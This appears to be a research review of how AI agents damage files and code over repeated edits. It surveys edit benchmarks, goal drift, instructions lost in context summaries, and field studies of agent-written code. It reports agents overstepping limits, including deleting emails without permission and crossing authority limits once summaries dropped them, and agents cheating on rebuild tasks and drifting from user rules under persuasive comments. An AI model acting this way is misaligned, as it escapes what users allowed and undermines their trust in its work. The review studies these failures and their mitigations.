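Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, describe two ways an agent can get an edit to office files wrong. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to correct California's electricity total for January in a workbook and a related presentation. If the agent corrects the workbook but leaves the old figure in the presentation's chart, it has *under-edited*. If it rewrites the raw records behind the total, it has *over-edited*. *EditPropBench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific manuscripts, makes a similar distinction between sentences that must change and protected sentences, which must not. Its *collateral damage rate* is the share of protected sentences that a revision damages.

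Wu and Wu tested three commercial products, including OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Sol, on 170 tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations and documents. In the 50 easiest tasks, Codex made every requested change correctly, but eight of its workbooks failed because a hidden sheet had become visible. That may be harmless if the sheet contains the options for a menu, but not if it contains salaries. In the tasks of medium difficulty, 49 of Codex's results met every requirement for the new content, but five of these failed another check.

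Some over-editing leaves no visible sign. According to the person who ran the tests, the product WorkBuddy replaced a formula for an average with a fixed number in one task. The number was correct at the time, but it would not update with the source data, so the next correct edit to that data would make the spreadsheet wrong. In another task, WorkBuddy changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance and dropped the condition that the invoice had to be compliant.

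None of the three products passed any of the 50 hardest tasks, which each combined a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. This is weak evidence of over-editing, because no result met all the requirements for new content either. Wu and Wu also warn that their checks may reject acceptable alternatives. All 49 complete sets of files that Codex delivered failed the check on unrelated document text, which could mean that Codex changed too much or that the check was too strict.

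Two November 2026 studies of Microsoft Word give different impressions of how common unrequested changes are. In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) took real Word files, reset the formatting of one object in each and asked agents to restore it. When Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document, it left all the other content the researchers checked unchanged in 89.6% of cases. Common types of damage were changes to the text, formatting that spread to unrelated objects and changes to the document's structure. If each edit had an independent 10.4% chance of such damage, about a third of documents would be undamaged after ten edits. The slowdown in DELEGATE-52 suggests this forecast is too pessimistic.

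The newer Claude Opus 5 did much better in *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It passed 87.1% of 642 editing tasks, compared with an average of 82.8% for three people. Of the 59 documents it delivered with errors, the researchers classified only five, less than 1% of all tasks, as having changes in the wrong place or changes that nobody had requested. Most of the other errors were wrong settings or faulty structure in the part that Opus 5 was supposed to edit.

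The model probably explains only part of the difference between the two results. Park and colleagues wrote explicit instructions and built a simple document for each task, with little else in it to damage. Their software checked only selected properties outside the target, whereas Ding and colleagues compared a much larger part of each document. Both studies started every request from an undamaged file, so neither can show how errors build up.

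Stricter control over how an agent edits may also help. *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) describes a system for editing presentations that identifies the objects to change before it edits them. It restricts each agent to a few of 37 predefined tools, then checks every edit and corrects or reverses the ones that fail. With each of five models, the system kept the preservation score above 97% and completed between 66.7% and 74.9% of the tasks. The completion rate matters because an agent that changed nothing would preserve everything.

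## Do agents lose sight of their instructions over long tasks?

Agents can lose sight of their instructions, but the newest models rarely lose track of what they are supposed to build. They are more likely to lose track of rules about how to work or what to leave alone, especially when the agent software replaces a long history with a summary. Older models sometimes drifted from the goal itself, and several models from 2025 still did when they took over a task from an agent that had already drifted.

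An agent can stop following an instruction for several reasons. The instruction may have less influence as more text piles up after it, or a summary may leave it out. The agent may also imitate its own earlier output, or the code it finds, instead of doing what the user asked. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between goals that are missing from the agent's later context and goals that are still there but that the model no longer connects to what they refer to. In the upload example, the agent might still have the folder rule in its context but fail to apply it to a new import function.

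### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can combine instructions from several messages. They split 600 complete instructions into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then says in later messages how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

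All 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse when they received the instruction in parts than when they received it all at once, by 39% on average. Their best attempts at each task were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models tended to guess missing details, answer too early and then build on their wrong answers. They also relied more on the first and last messages than on those in between.

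The table gives average scores on four of the six kinds of task for two models.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, each repeating the earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 76.6 | 66.5 |

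GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in the last row than in the second, even though the final message in the last row contains the same information as the single message in the second. The likely reason is the conversation before that final message, which includes the model's own wrong answers. Those answers stay in the conversation even after a reminder repeats the instruction.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the underlying problem is that models misunderstand what the user wants, not that they lack ability. Training results also suggest that models have the ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to handle instructions scattered across messages as they would complete ones, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. They note that even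 frontier models still had the weakness in May 2026.

### A design spread over sixty requests

Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, ran a similar test on coding agents. They took 20 machine-learning papers, divided the methods into 371 components and wrote about 60 requests per paper that gradually revealed the design. Claude Code and Codex each built every method twice, once from the requests and once from the complete paper. They call the loss of faithfulness to a gradually revealed design SLUMP, short for "faithfulness loss under emergent specification".

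An AI judge scored each component from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful to the design). The researchers also measured how much code from separate modules the final program reused.

| Agent and source of the design | Average component score | Module code reused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, from requests | 2.72 | 15% |
| Claude Code, from the paper | 3.03 | 30% |
| Codex, from requests | 3.24 | 15% |
| Codex, from the paper | 3.25 | 29% |

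Codex implemented the components equally well whether the design arrived all at once or in pieces, but both agents left more of their earlier work unused when it arrived in pieces. For example, in a program for modelling large molecules, the user had settled by turn 40 on a step that updates three quantities, including a set of coordinates. The agent wrote this step as a separate module, but when it later assembled the final model, it bypassed the module and wrote a simpler version that didn't update the coordinates. The agents' own tests rarely exposed such losses, because pass rates had little correlation with faithfulness to the design.

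Part of the gap may come from how the instructions were given rather than from forgetting. The requests stated only about two thirds of the components unambiguously, so the agent had to infer the rest, whereas the paper described the whole method in one place. The researchers also scored only the finished programs, so they can't tell when each loss occurred.

They then added a system called ProjectGuard, which records design decisions outside the conversation and briefs the agent before each request. Claude Code's average component score rose to 3.00, closing 90% of the gap. This suggests that losing track of decisions was a large part of Claude Code's problem. Codex, which had almost no gap, improved little on this score but reused more of its earlier code.

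### Does distance or imitation cause goal drift?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had AI agents manage a simulated investment fund. The agents had standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. They then received emails and news stories containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to adopt it. All four models, all from 2024, drifted from their instructions to some extent, but stating the goal more emphatically nearly eliminated the drift.

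The agents had more trouble when they had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, even after temporary phases of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

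To find out why, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most models drifted much less, even though the original goal was just as far back in the context. In another test, the researchers replaced only the agent's responses with random text, and the agents drifted more as the context contained more of these responses. Distance alone therefore seems to matter little compared with the agents' tendency to imitate earlier text in the context. Arike and colleagues call the evidence for imitation only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

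*UltraHorizon* (2025) describes a related problem, "in-context locking", in which agents stick to their first assumptions and habits during long exploration tasks. The output of one model, GLM-4.5, became more predictable as the tasks went on.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment experiment with newer models. They scored drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) ÷ total budget

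An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Under the original pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps, but the newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, stayed at about zero.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps before another model took over for 10. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. When the inherited history also included 32 steps of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. A coding agent with the same tendency would apply a rule to new code and leave existing violations in place.

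Text in a repository can also pull an agent away from its instructions. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models 12 coding requests in random order. A file of standing instructions contained a rule, and the code contained comments with arguments against it. In one setting, the rule was to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of repeating the check before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but its violation rate reached 100% by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke this rule.

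The agents mostly drifted towards security and privacy, so their code was sometimes safer than the user had asked for. But Grok Code Fast 1 also drifted the other way, and stopped anonymising user records when comments claimed the full data were needed. Because the agents saw more of these comments as the session went on, the experiment can't separate the effects of a long session and repeated persuasion.

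### What summaries leave out

Agent software often shortens the history before the context window is full, because models tend to do worse with very long contexts. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls that decline "context rot" and the shortening *compaction*. *KVMem* (2026) points out that compaction must choose what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. Two different histories can also produce the same summary. Suppose one user says that no file may leave the upload folder and another says nothing about it. If both summaries read "write an import function for uploaded files", the agent has no reason to treat the two users differently.

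Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted no emails in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but after compaction, when the user told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of them.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. We calculate that the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it remained (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary also changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a more general risk that a summary, by restating the agent's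 situation in a different voice, can change what the agent treats as settled and how cautious it thinks it should be.

The danger comes mainly from what a summary of the agent's history omits, not from the summary's length. In the experiments in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never crossed the limits on their authority when they had the full history or a shortened version that kept those limits. When the shortened version omitted those limits, agents crossed them in 87% of runs.

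Frontier models also leave rules out of their summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and write an original implementation. Although the prompt for each summary asked the model to keep such constraints, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

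Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that disappears is unlikely to return. The rise in omissions from earlier to later summaries may be somewhat exaggerated, because the GPT models, which left out more rules, compacted often and may account for more of the late summaries.

Losing the rules did not necessarily hurt the agents' scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened early or late, since they could reread their own files to see what they had built. They could not recover the rules this way, because the rules existed only in the conversation. But the missing rules don't explain when agents started to cheat, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

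Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary dropped 19% of them overall, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of constraint:

| What the user specified | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should not do or touch | 36.8% |

The summaries that Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of constraints on average, far fewer than in these real sessions. Their tests used mostly smaller open models and placed a single constraint at the start of about 100,000 tokens of text, often combined from unrelated conversations. When the text was only 10,000 tokens long, the models kept about 90% of the constraints in one of the datasets.

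### When the agent edits its own memory

Some agents keep a file of lessons or instructions and revise it as they work. This file is both the agent's memory and the artifact being edited, so damage to it becomes agent drift. If an edit removes a rule, the rule will be missing in every later session that relies on the file, even one that starts with a fresh conversation.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that worked through tasks involving apps such as email. After each task, a model rewrote the agent's whole playbook of strategies. At step 60, the playbook had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. In the next step, the model cut the playbook to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no playbook.

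When a model rewrites a whole file, each entry survives only if the model writes it out again. A single bad rewrite can therefore destroy all the lessons the agent has saved in it. Even if each rewrite had only a 1% chance of doing this, the chance of it happening at least once in 100 rewrites would be 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

Zhang and colleagues' system, ACE, stores the playbook as separate numbered entries. After a task, the model proposes a few new entries, and ordinary software adds them. The model never has to reproduce the old entries, so it can't shorten them by accident. The software also removes near-duplicates, which could delete a useful distinction. With the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE averaged 59.5% on the app tasks, compared with 51.9% for the system that rewrote its playbook. ACE also analyses successes and failures in a separate step, so adding small entries instead of rewriting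 the playbook may not account for the whole difference.

Updating a playbook through small additions keeps wrong lessons as well as right ones. On a financial labelling task where ACE had no correct answers to learn from, accuracy fell from 70.7% without a playbook to 67.3% with one.

Notes that one agent leaves for the next can deteriorate in a similar way. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), all six models lost knowledge when a new agent took over with only a short note from the previous agent. Most of the loss occurred because each agent based its note on the one before. Changing agents did no harm in itself, and the length limit on notes explained only part of the loss.

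### Do current models still drift?

The newest models seem to stay on task in large projects with a fixed goal. *3D GameDev Arena* (November 2026) had agents build browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls, with several compactions. None of the tested combinations of model and software drifted from the game it was supposed to build.

When agents strayed from their instructions, they were more likely to depart from the plan or break a rule about the working process than to abandon the game they had been asked to build. In the last quarter of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4%, but it still worked towards the requested game 100% of the time. Nearly all the work outside the plan served that goal, and it was often outside the plan only because it involved features approved later. Kimi K3 scored 96.1% for keeping to its goal,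 or 99.3% excluding violations of process rules.

This fits Salle and colleagues' real sessions, where summaries usually kept the features to build and more often lost the rules about how to work. A half-finished game shows the agent what it is building, but the game's files may not record that the user wanted to approve each new library. The new result is therefore weaker evidence that current models will keep a rule that isn't recorded in the files, or follow a user who changes the goal partway through.

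### Telling agent drift from a damaged artifact

Agent drift can't explain all the damage from repeated editing. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment and in *SlopCodeBench* did damage even though every request started a fresh conversation. Forgetting was a minor cause of failure even when Ma and colleagues' agents worked within single conversations.

Longer tasks make it harder to tell whether a failure comes from the agent's history or from damage to the code, because the history and the code grow together. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) found lower scores on longer tasks, which would fit inconsistencies gradually building up in the code, but the longer tasks also had different content. A clearer test would give a fresh agent the late version of the code and give an agent with a long history the original version. If only the fresh agent failed, the damage would be in the code. If only the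 agent with the long history failed, the cause would be its history. Menon and colleagues did something like the second half of this test when they gave new models another agent's history.

If an agent has forgotten that files must stay in the upload folder, a reminder may be enough to make it write the next function correctly. But the reminder won't fix a function it already wrote without the path check, and a later agent may copy that function.

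## What do real projects that use coding agents show?

Real projects that use coding agents show no sudden drop in quality. Agent-written code seems to last about as long as human-written code, but studies disagree on whether it needs more bug fixes. Nobody appears to have measured whether files that agents edit many times accumulate more defects than comparable files that people edit.

Field studies include what most of the experiments left out, such as reviewers, established tests and users who complain. However, researchers can't control which tasks go to agents, and they mostly see only damage that somebody noticed.

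### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

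AI may not have caused the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they could link a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase appeared among all developers at once in early 2026.

The simple measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

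But people examined less of the code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports, from other data, that human comments per thousand changed lines fell by about half from early 2024, even on pull requests with no sign of AI use.

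### What a revert count leaves out

A revert usually means that somebody noticed a problem and found it easier to undo the change than to repair it. Most of the damage in this report's examples would not lead to a revert. If a developer discovered the missing path check in the upload function a year later, other code would probably depend on the faster version, so the developer would add a new check and leave the old edit in place. If nobody discovered it, there would be no revert either. Some reverts also have nothing to do with defects, for example when a team postpones a feature.

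He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. Less reassuringly, they estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or old defects that developers finally had time for. The gains in output were concentrated in repositories created since 2022, so the study gives less evidence about heavy AI editing of old code.

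Revert rates in open-source projects differ between agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests, dated December 2024 to July 2025, for 90 days each. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin, an agent that works largely unsupervised. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate.

These figures are imprecise. Kraishan searched for commits with revert-style messages that touched each pull request's most-changed file, so the counts may include commits that undid a different change to that file. The Codex figure also includes many projects that contributed no human pull requests to the comparison. Codex may therefore have a low rate partly because people used it in less active projects.

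### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines how whole projects changed after adopting Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It covers 806 GitHub projects that added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025, and 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and similar age and recent activity. It estimates Cursor's effect by comparing how the two groups changed over time.

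The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month, they made 15% more commits, and after that there was no significant gain in lines added or commits. The increases in static-analysis warnings and code complexity lasted, with warnings 30% higher than expected and complexity 42% higher over the whole period after adoption.

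The warning and complexity figures are totals for the whole project, so they rise as the project grows. When a second analysis accounted for the number of lines, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to 9%. Most of the apparent decline in quality therefore came from having more code. A larger codebase still takes more work to maintain, but these results are weak evidence that Cursor's edits damaged previously sound code.

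The researchers also found that development slowed as projects became more complex. They report that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines of code added the next month by 64.5%, but this seems to be a calculation error. Their coefficient of −0.718 on logarithmic scales gives a reduction of 1 − 2^−0.718, or 39%. A 42% rise in complexity would cut output by about 22%, far too little to cancel the first month's gain. The researchers suspect that some developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

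A configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and some of the comparison projects may have used other AI tools. The data end in August 2025, so the study doesn't cover newer agents.

### Does agent-written code last?

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked when individual lines of code were changed or deleted in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. At any given age, agent-written lines were 11% more likely to be changed than human-written lines in the same project, but the 95% interval ran from 15% less likely to 45% more likely. Projects also differed greatly.

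*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. The study followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects until the end of 2025 and analysed them in 88 ways. The table compares two of these methods. The second column pools all projects. The third compares agents only with people in the same projects, over the whole period, and a value below 1 means that agent-written lines were changed less often.

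| Author | Lines unchanged after three weeks, all projects | Rate of change relative to human lines in the same projects (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 77.2% | 0.38 (0.15–3.70) |
| Claude Code | 81.8% | 0.93 (0.14–1.95) |
| Devin | 88.6% | 1.06 (0.41–2.08) |
| People | 91.7% | 1 |
| Codex | 93.2% | 0.83 (0.47–1.22) |
| Copilot | 96.1% | 0.65 (0.46–0.95) |

Cursor's code looks the least durable when the data are pooled across projects and the most durable when code is compared within projects, but its interval is too wide to support either conclusion. Only Copilot's code clearly differed from human code, and it lasted longer.

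Treating each changed line as an independent observation can make a chance difference look certain, because one commit can reorganise a file and change thousands of lines at once. When Rahman and colleagues analysed lines this way, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 did, no more than would be expected by chance.

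Survival also doesn't reliably show that code is good. Developers may leave a line alone because it is correct, because nobody uses it or because they are afraid to change it. These studies follow the lines that agents add, but the harm in the upload example came from lines the model removed. The remaining lines could survive for years even though the function was unsafe.

### Does it need more fixes?

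Bug-fix counts address the question more directly, but the results conflict. Xia and Miller found that agent-written lines had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes than human-written ones (interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired a specific earlier one. Human reviewers and an AI judge checked whether each candidate was such a fix. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' pull requests had needed a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

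That gap may be too large because the researchers looked for fixes only among the pull requests in the AIDev dataset, which, according to Kraishan, contains only a sample of the human ones. Since people mostly fix people's code, the search probably missed more of the fixes to human work. The missing pull requests could also have inflated the share of fixes to agents' work that came from the same agent, which the researchers put at 69.6%. Rahman and colleagues counted all later changes to agent-written code, not just fixes, and found that people made 87.7% of them.

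Two other studies found no higher rate of defects in agents' code. After correcting for labelling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the commits that changed earlier code were bug fixes, whether agents or people had written that code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the commits that had introduced the bugs, and found that agents' pull requests contained such commits slightly less often than people's. The usual tracing method looks up the commit that last edited the lines a fix changes. A fix that only adds a missing check changes no existing line, so the method is poorly suited to finding commits that deleted protections.

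Part of the disagreement comes from how commits are classified as fixes. One commit in Rahman and colleagues' data had a message beginning with "fix:", but it only changed the style of 128 lines that Devin had written. Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data. With labels based mainly on keywords, the corrective rate was 32% lower for agent-written code than for human code, but with labels from AI models it was 37% higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's labels agreed very well with a human check of 100 commits, so their result may still be right for their projects.

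The security results conflict as well. Xia and Miller found that agents' commits introduced 14% more security warnings per changed line than people's, and that the rate of serious warnings was 51% higher. Kraishan searched for a short list of risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found them in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Neither study checked whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

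Xia and Miller's results suggest that review matters. The rate at which a project's agent-written lines were changed, divided by the rate for its human-written lines, was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. This association may not be causal, since projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

### Vendors' churn reports

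GitClear, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, drew early attention to this subject with reports that code churn was rising as AI assistance spread, with more code being changed within two weeks of being written. Rahman and colleagues describe these reports as measuring total churn across millions of changed lines.

This is weak evidence that AI damages code. A general trend can't show whether AI wrote the lines that developers later rewrote, and software development changed in many other ways over the same years. Rewriting new code within two weeks may also be a normal part of finishing a feature. GitClear also has a commercial interest, because concern about churn makes its measurements more valuable.

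A more direct test gave a less alarming result. In the projects Rahman and colleagues studied, developers or agents had changed 9.6% of human-written lines within 14 days of merging, compared with 12.0% of lines written by Devin and 8.3% of lines written by the other four agents combined.

### Has anyone measured churn and defects for AI edits?

No published study appears to have tested whether defects rise faster with repeated agent edits than with repeated human edits. Three results come close.

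Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. If each doubling of commits multiplies the odds by the same factor, that factor is about 1.7. The number of commits roughly measures rounds of editing, but difficult tasks need more commits and also leave more bugs, so difficulty may explain part of the link. The result covers only single pull requests, so it doesn't show what happens to a file over a year.

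Xia and Miller followed whole projects month by month. When the agent-written share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. The increase was similar for commits by people. This is consistent with defects building up, but the share of agent-written code doesn't show how often anyone edited the code, since a project can reach 50% through one large addition or hundreds of small revisions.

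*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 bug fixes that agents made in Python projects. Some agents introduced more code-quality problems than others, but the differences largely disappeared once the researchers divided the number of problems by the amount of code changed. Larger changes introduced more problems, much as they do in human projects. However, the study didn't compare the agents' fixes with human ones or follow the files afterwards.

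### The missing study

The missing study would have to distinguish whether agent-written code has more bugs from the start or gets worse faster with each further edit. The numbers in this invented example are average bugs per file over the following year.

| Who edited the file | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Agents, worse from the start | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Agents, worse with each edit | 1.5 | 12.0 |

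In the second row, agents' files have 50% more bugs than people's files at both points, but bugs grow fourfold in both groups. In the third row, bugs in agents' files grow eightfold. A study that only compares the average agent-written file with the average human-written one can't distinguish these two cases.

Researchers could compare files in the same project where either agents or people had made nearly all the recent edits, and fit a model such as:

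log(expected bugs) = project + α × agent + β × log(edits) + γ × agent × log(edits) + controls

Here "agent" is 1 for files that agents edited and 0 for files that people edited. β measures how quickly bugs rise with human edits, and γ measures how much faster they rise with agent edits. In the example, β is 0.60, and γ is 0 in the second row and 0.30 in the third.

Researchers would need to control for each file's size, earlier bugs and test coverage. Importance is harder to measure, but they could count how many other files depend on the file and how often users run it. They would also need to record each edit's purpose and whether anyone reviewed it. Otherwise, agents might look safer only because people gave them easy tasks, or more dangerous because people used them to repair bad code.

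The researchers should count edits over one period, perhaps six months, and then look for bugs that those edits introduced. They should count repairs of older bugs separately. The search for new bugs should last at least a year, because half the faults in the Linux study took longer than that to disappear. At the start, the researchers should also write tests of each file's behaviour, including its security rules. They should keep these tests hidden from the developers and agents and rerun them at the end, which could reveal losses that no user had reported.

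Counting the edits is difficult too, because a project's history records only commits. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that this history omits bugs that an agent introduced and fixed before committing. The study recovered some of these bugs from the records of Claude Code sessions.

Open-source data often don't show who made an edit. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several methods to find 850,157 commits by Claude Code. A search for its official account alone found only 3.3% of them. Some agents leave almost no trace in commits, so a "human" comparison group may contain a lot of AI-written code, which would make any real difference between the groups look smaller. A company like the one that doubled its output would be a better place to run the study because it has logs of who used which tool.

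Such a company could also run an experiment, randomly assigning similar parts of its software to agents or people for a year, with the same kinds of request and the same review. Random assignment would keep the comparison from being biased by buggy or important files attracting more edits. But the company would probably change models during the year, so the researchers would have to record which model made each edit. They would also need a very large number of files to draw conclusions about rare defects such as vulnerabilities.

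## What keeps a property intact through many edits?

Rerunning earlier tests after every edit, and returning to the last good version when the results get worse, has the best evidence behind it. Asking the model to preserve behaviour or write cleaner code helps less. Security scanners block the flaws they can detect but miss deleted protections. There is little evidence for any particular limit on the number of editing rounds. A machine-checked proof gives the strongest protection, but only for the exact statement it proves.

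### Rerunning tests and going back

Ma and colleagues tried this on two of the models in their eight-turn chains, with a procedure they call the *Verification Gate*. From the second turn onwards, it works like this:

1. The model writes a new version, and software outside the model runs the task's original tests on it.
2. If the new version passes at least as many tests as the previous turn's version, the software accepts it.
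3. If it passes fewer, the software rejects it and sends the model the last version that passed, the number of tests that failed and the current request.
4. The model tries once more. The software keeps the second attempt if it passes at least as many tests as the rejected one, and otherwise keeps the rejected one after all.

For comparison, Ma and colleagues tried a *recap*, which lists all earlier requirements before each new request. The table shows the average percentage of original tests passed at the first and last turns, and the share of tasks that ended with fewer tests passing than at the start.

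| Measure | DeepSeek-V3: tests passed | DeepSeek-V3: tasks with a loss | Llama-3.1-8B: tests passed | Llama-3.1-8B: tasks with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 → 75.8 | 43.2% | 76.1 → 31.6 | 72.9% |
| Recap | 91.2 → 80.1 | 36.7% | 76.1 → 35.8 | 68.3% |
| Gate | 91.1 → 87.9 | 12.5% | 76.1 → 47.3 | 54.8% |
| Both | 90.5 → 87.0 | 13.8% | 76.1 → 42.3 | 59.4% |

The gate raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8% to 87.9%, but 3.5 of those 12 points came from a better first turn, before the gate had done anything. The model's answers to the same request vary from run to run, so the fall in score from first to last turn is a fairer measure. The score fell 11.8 points with no protection, 11.1 with the recap and 3.2 with the gate, which means the recap hardly helped by this measure.

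Llama still lost 29 points with the gate. One reason is that the gate allows only one retry and keeps one of the two attempts even if both are worse than the previous version. The next turn then only has to match the lower score, so behaviour already lost doesn't trigger another retry.

The gate used the same tests that produced the final scores. The model never saw these tests, so it couldn't write code to fit them, but the software used them to choose between two attempts. The experiment therefore shows only that the gate protects tested behaviour. A better experiment would use half of the tests for the gate and the other half for scoring. The gate also didn't check whether the model had carried out the new request, so a retry that left out the requested validation could pass every test.

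We can estimate what a gate does over a long chain. Suppose an edit does damage with probability b, the tests notice the damage with probability c, and a retry then succeeds with probability r. The damage rate per round falls from b to

b × (1 − c × r)

If the damage rate is 2% per round, tests detect 80% of the damage and retries succeed half the time, the gate lowers the rate to 1.2%. After 100 rounds, 30% of artifacts are still undamaged, compared with 13% without the gate. A stricter gate, which keeps the old version whenever the retry also fails, lowers the rate to about 0.4% and leaves 67% undamaged, but it discards some of the requested changes. Neither gate helps with an unwritten property, because the tests detect none of the damage to it.

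### Who does the checking?

Agents can run tests themselves but often don't. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing steps with a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run. The researchers compared 17 ways of adding checks, using seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.2, on two sets of programming tasks.

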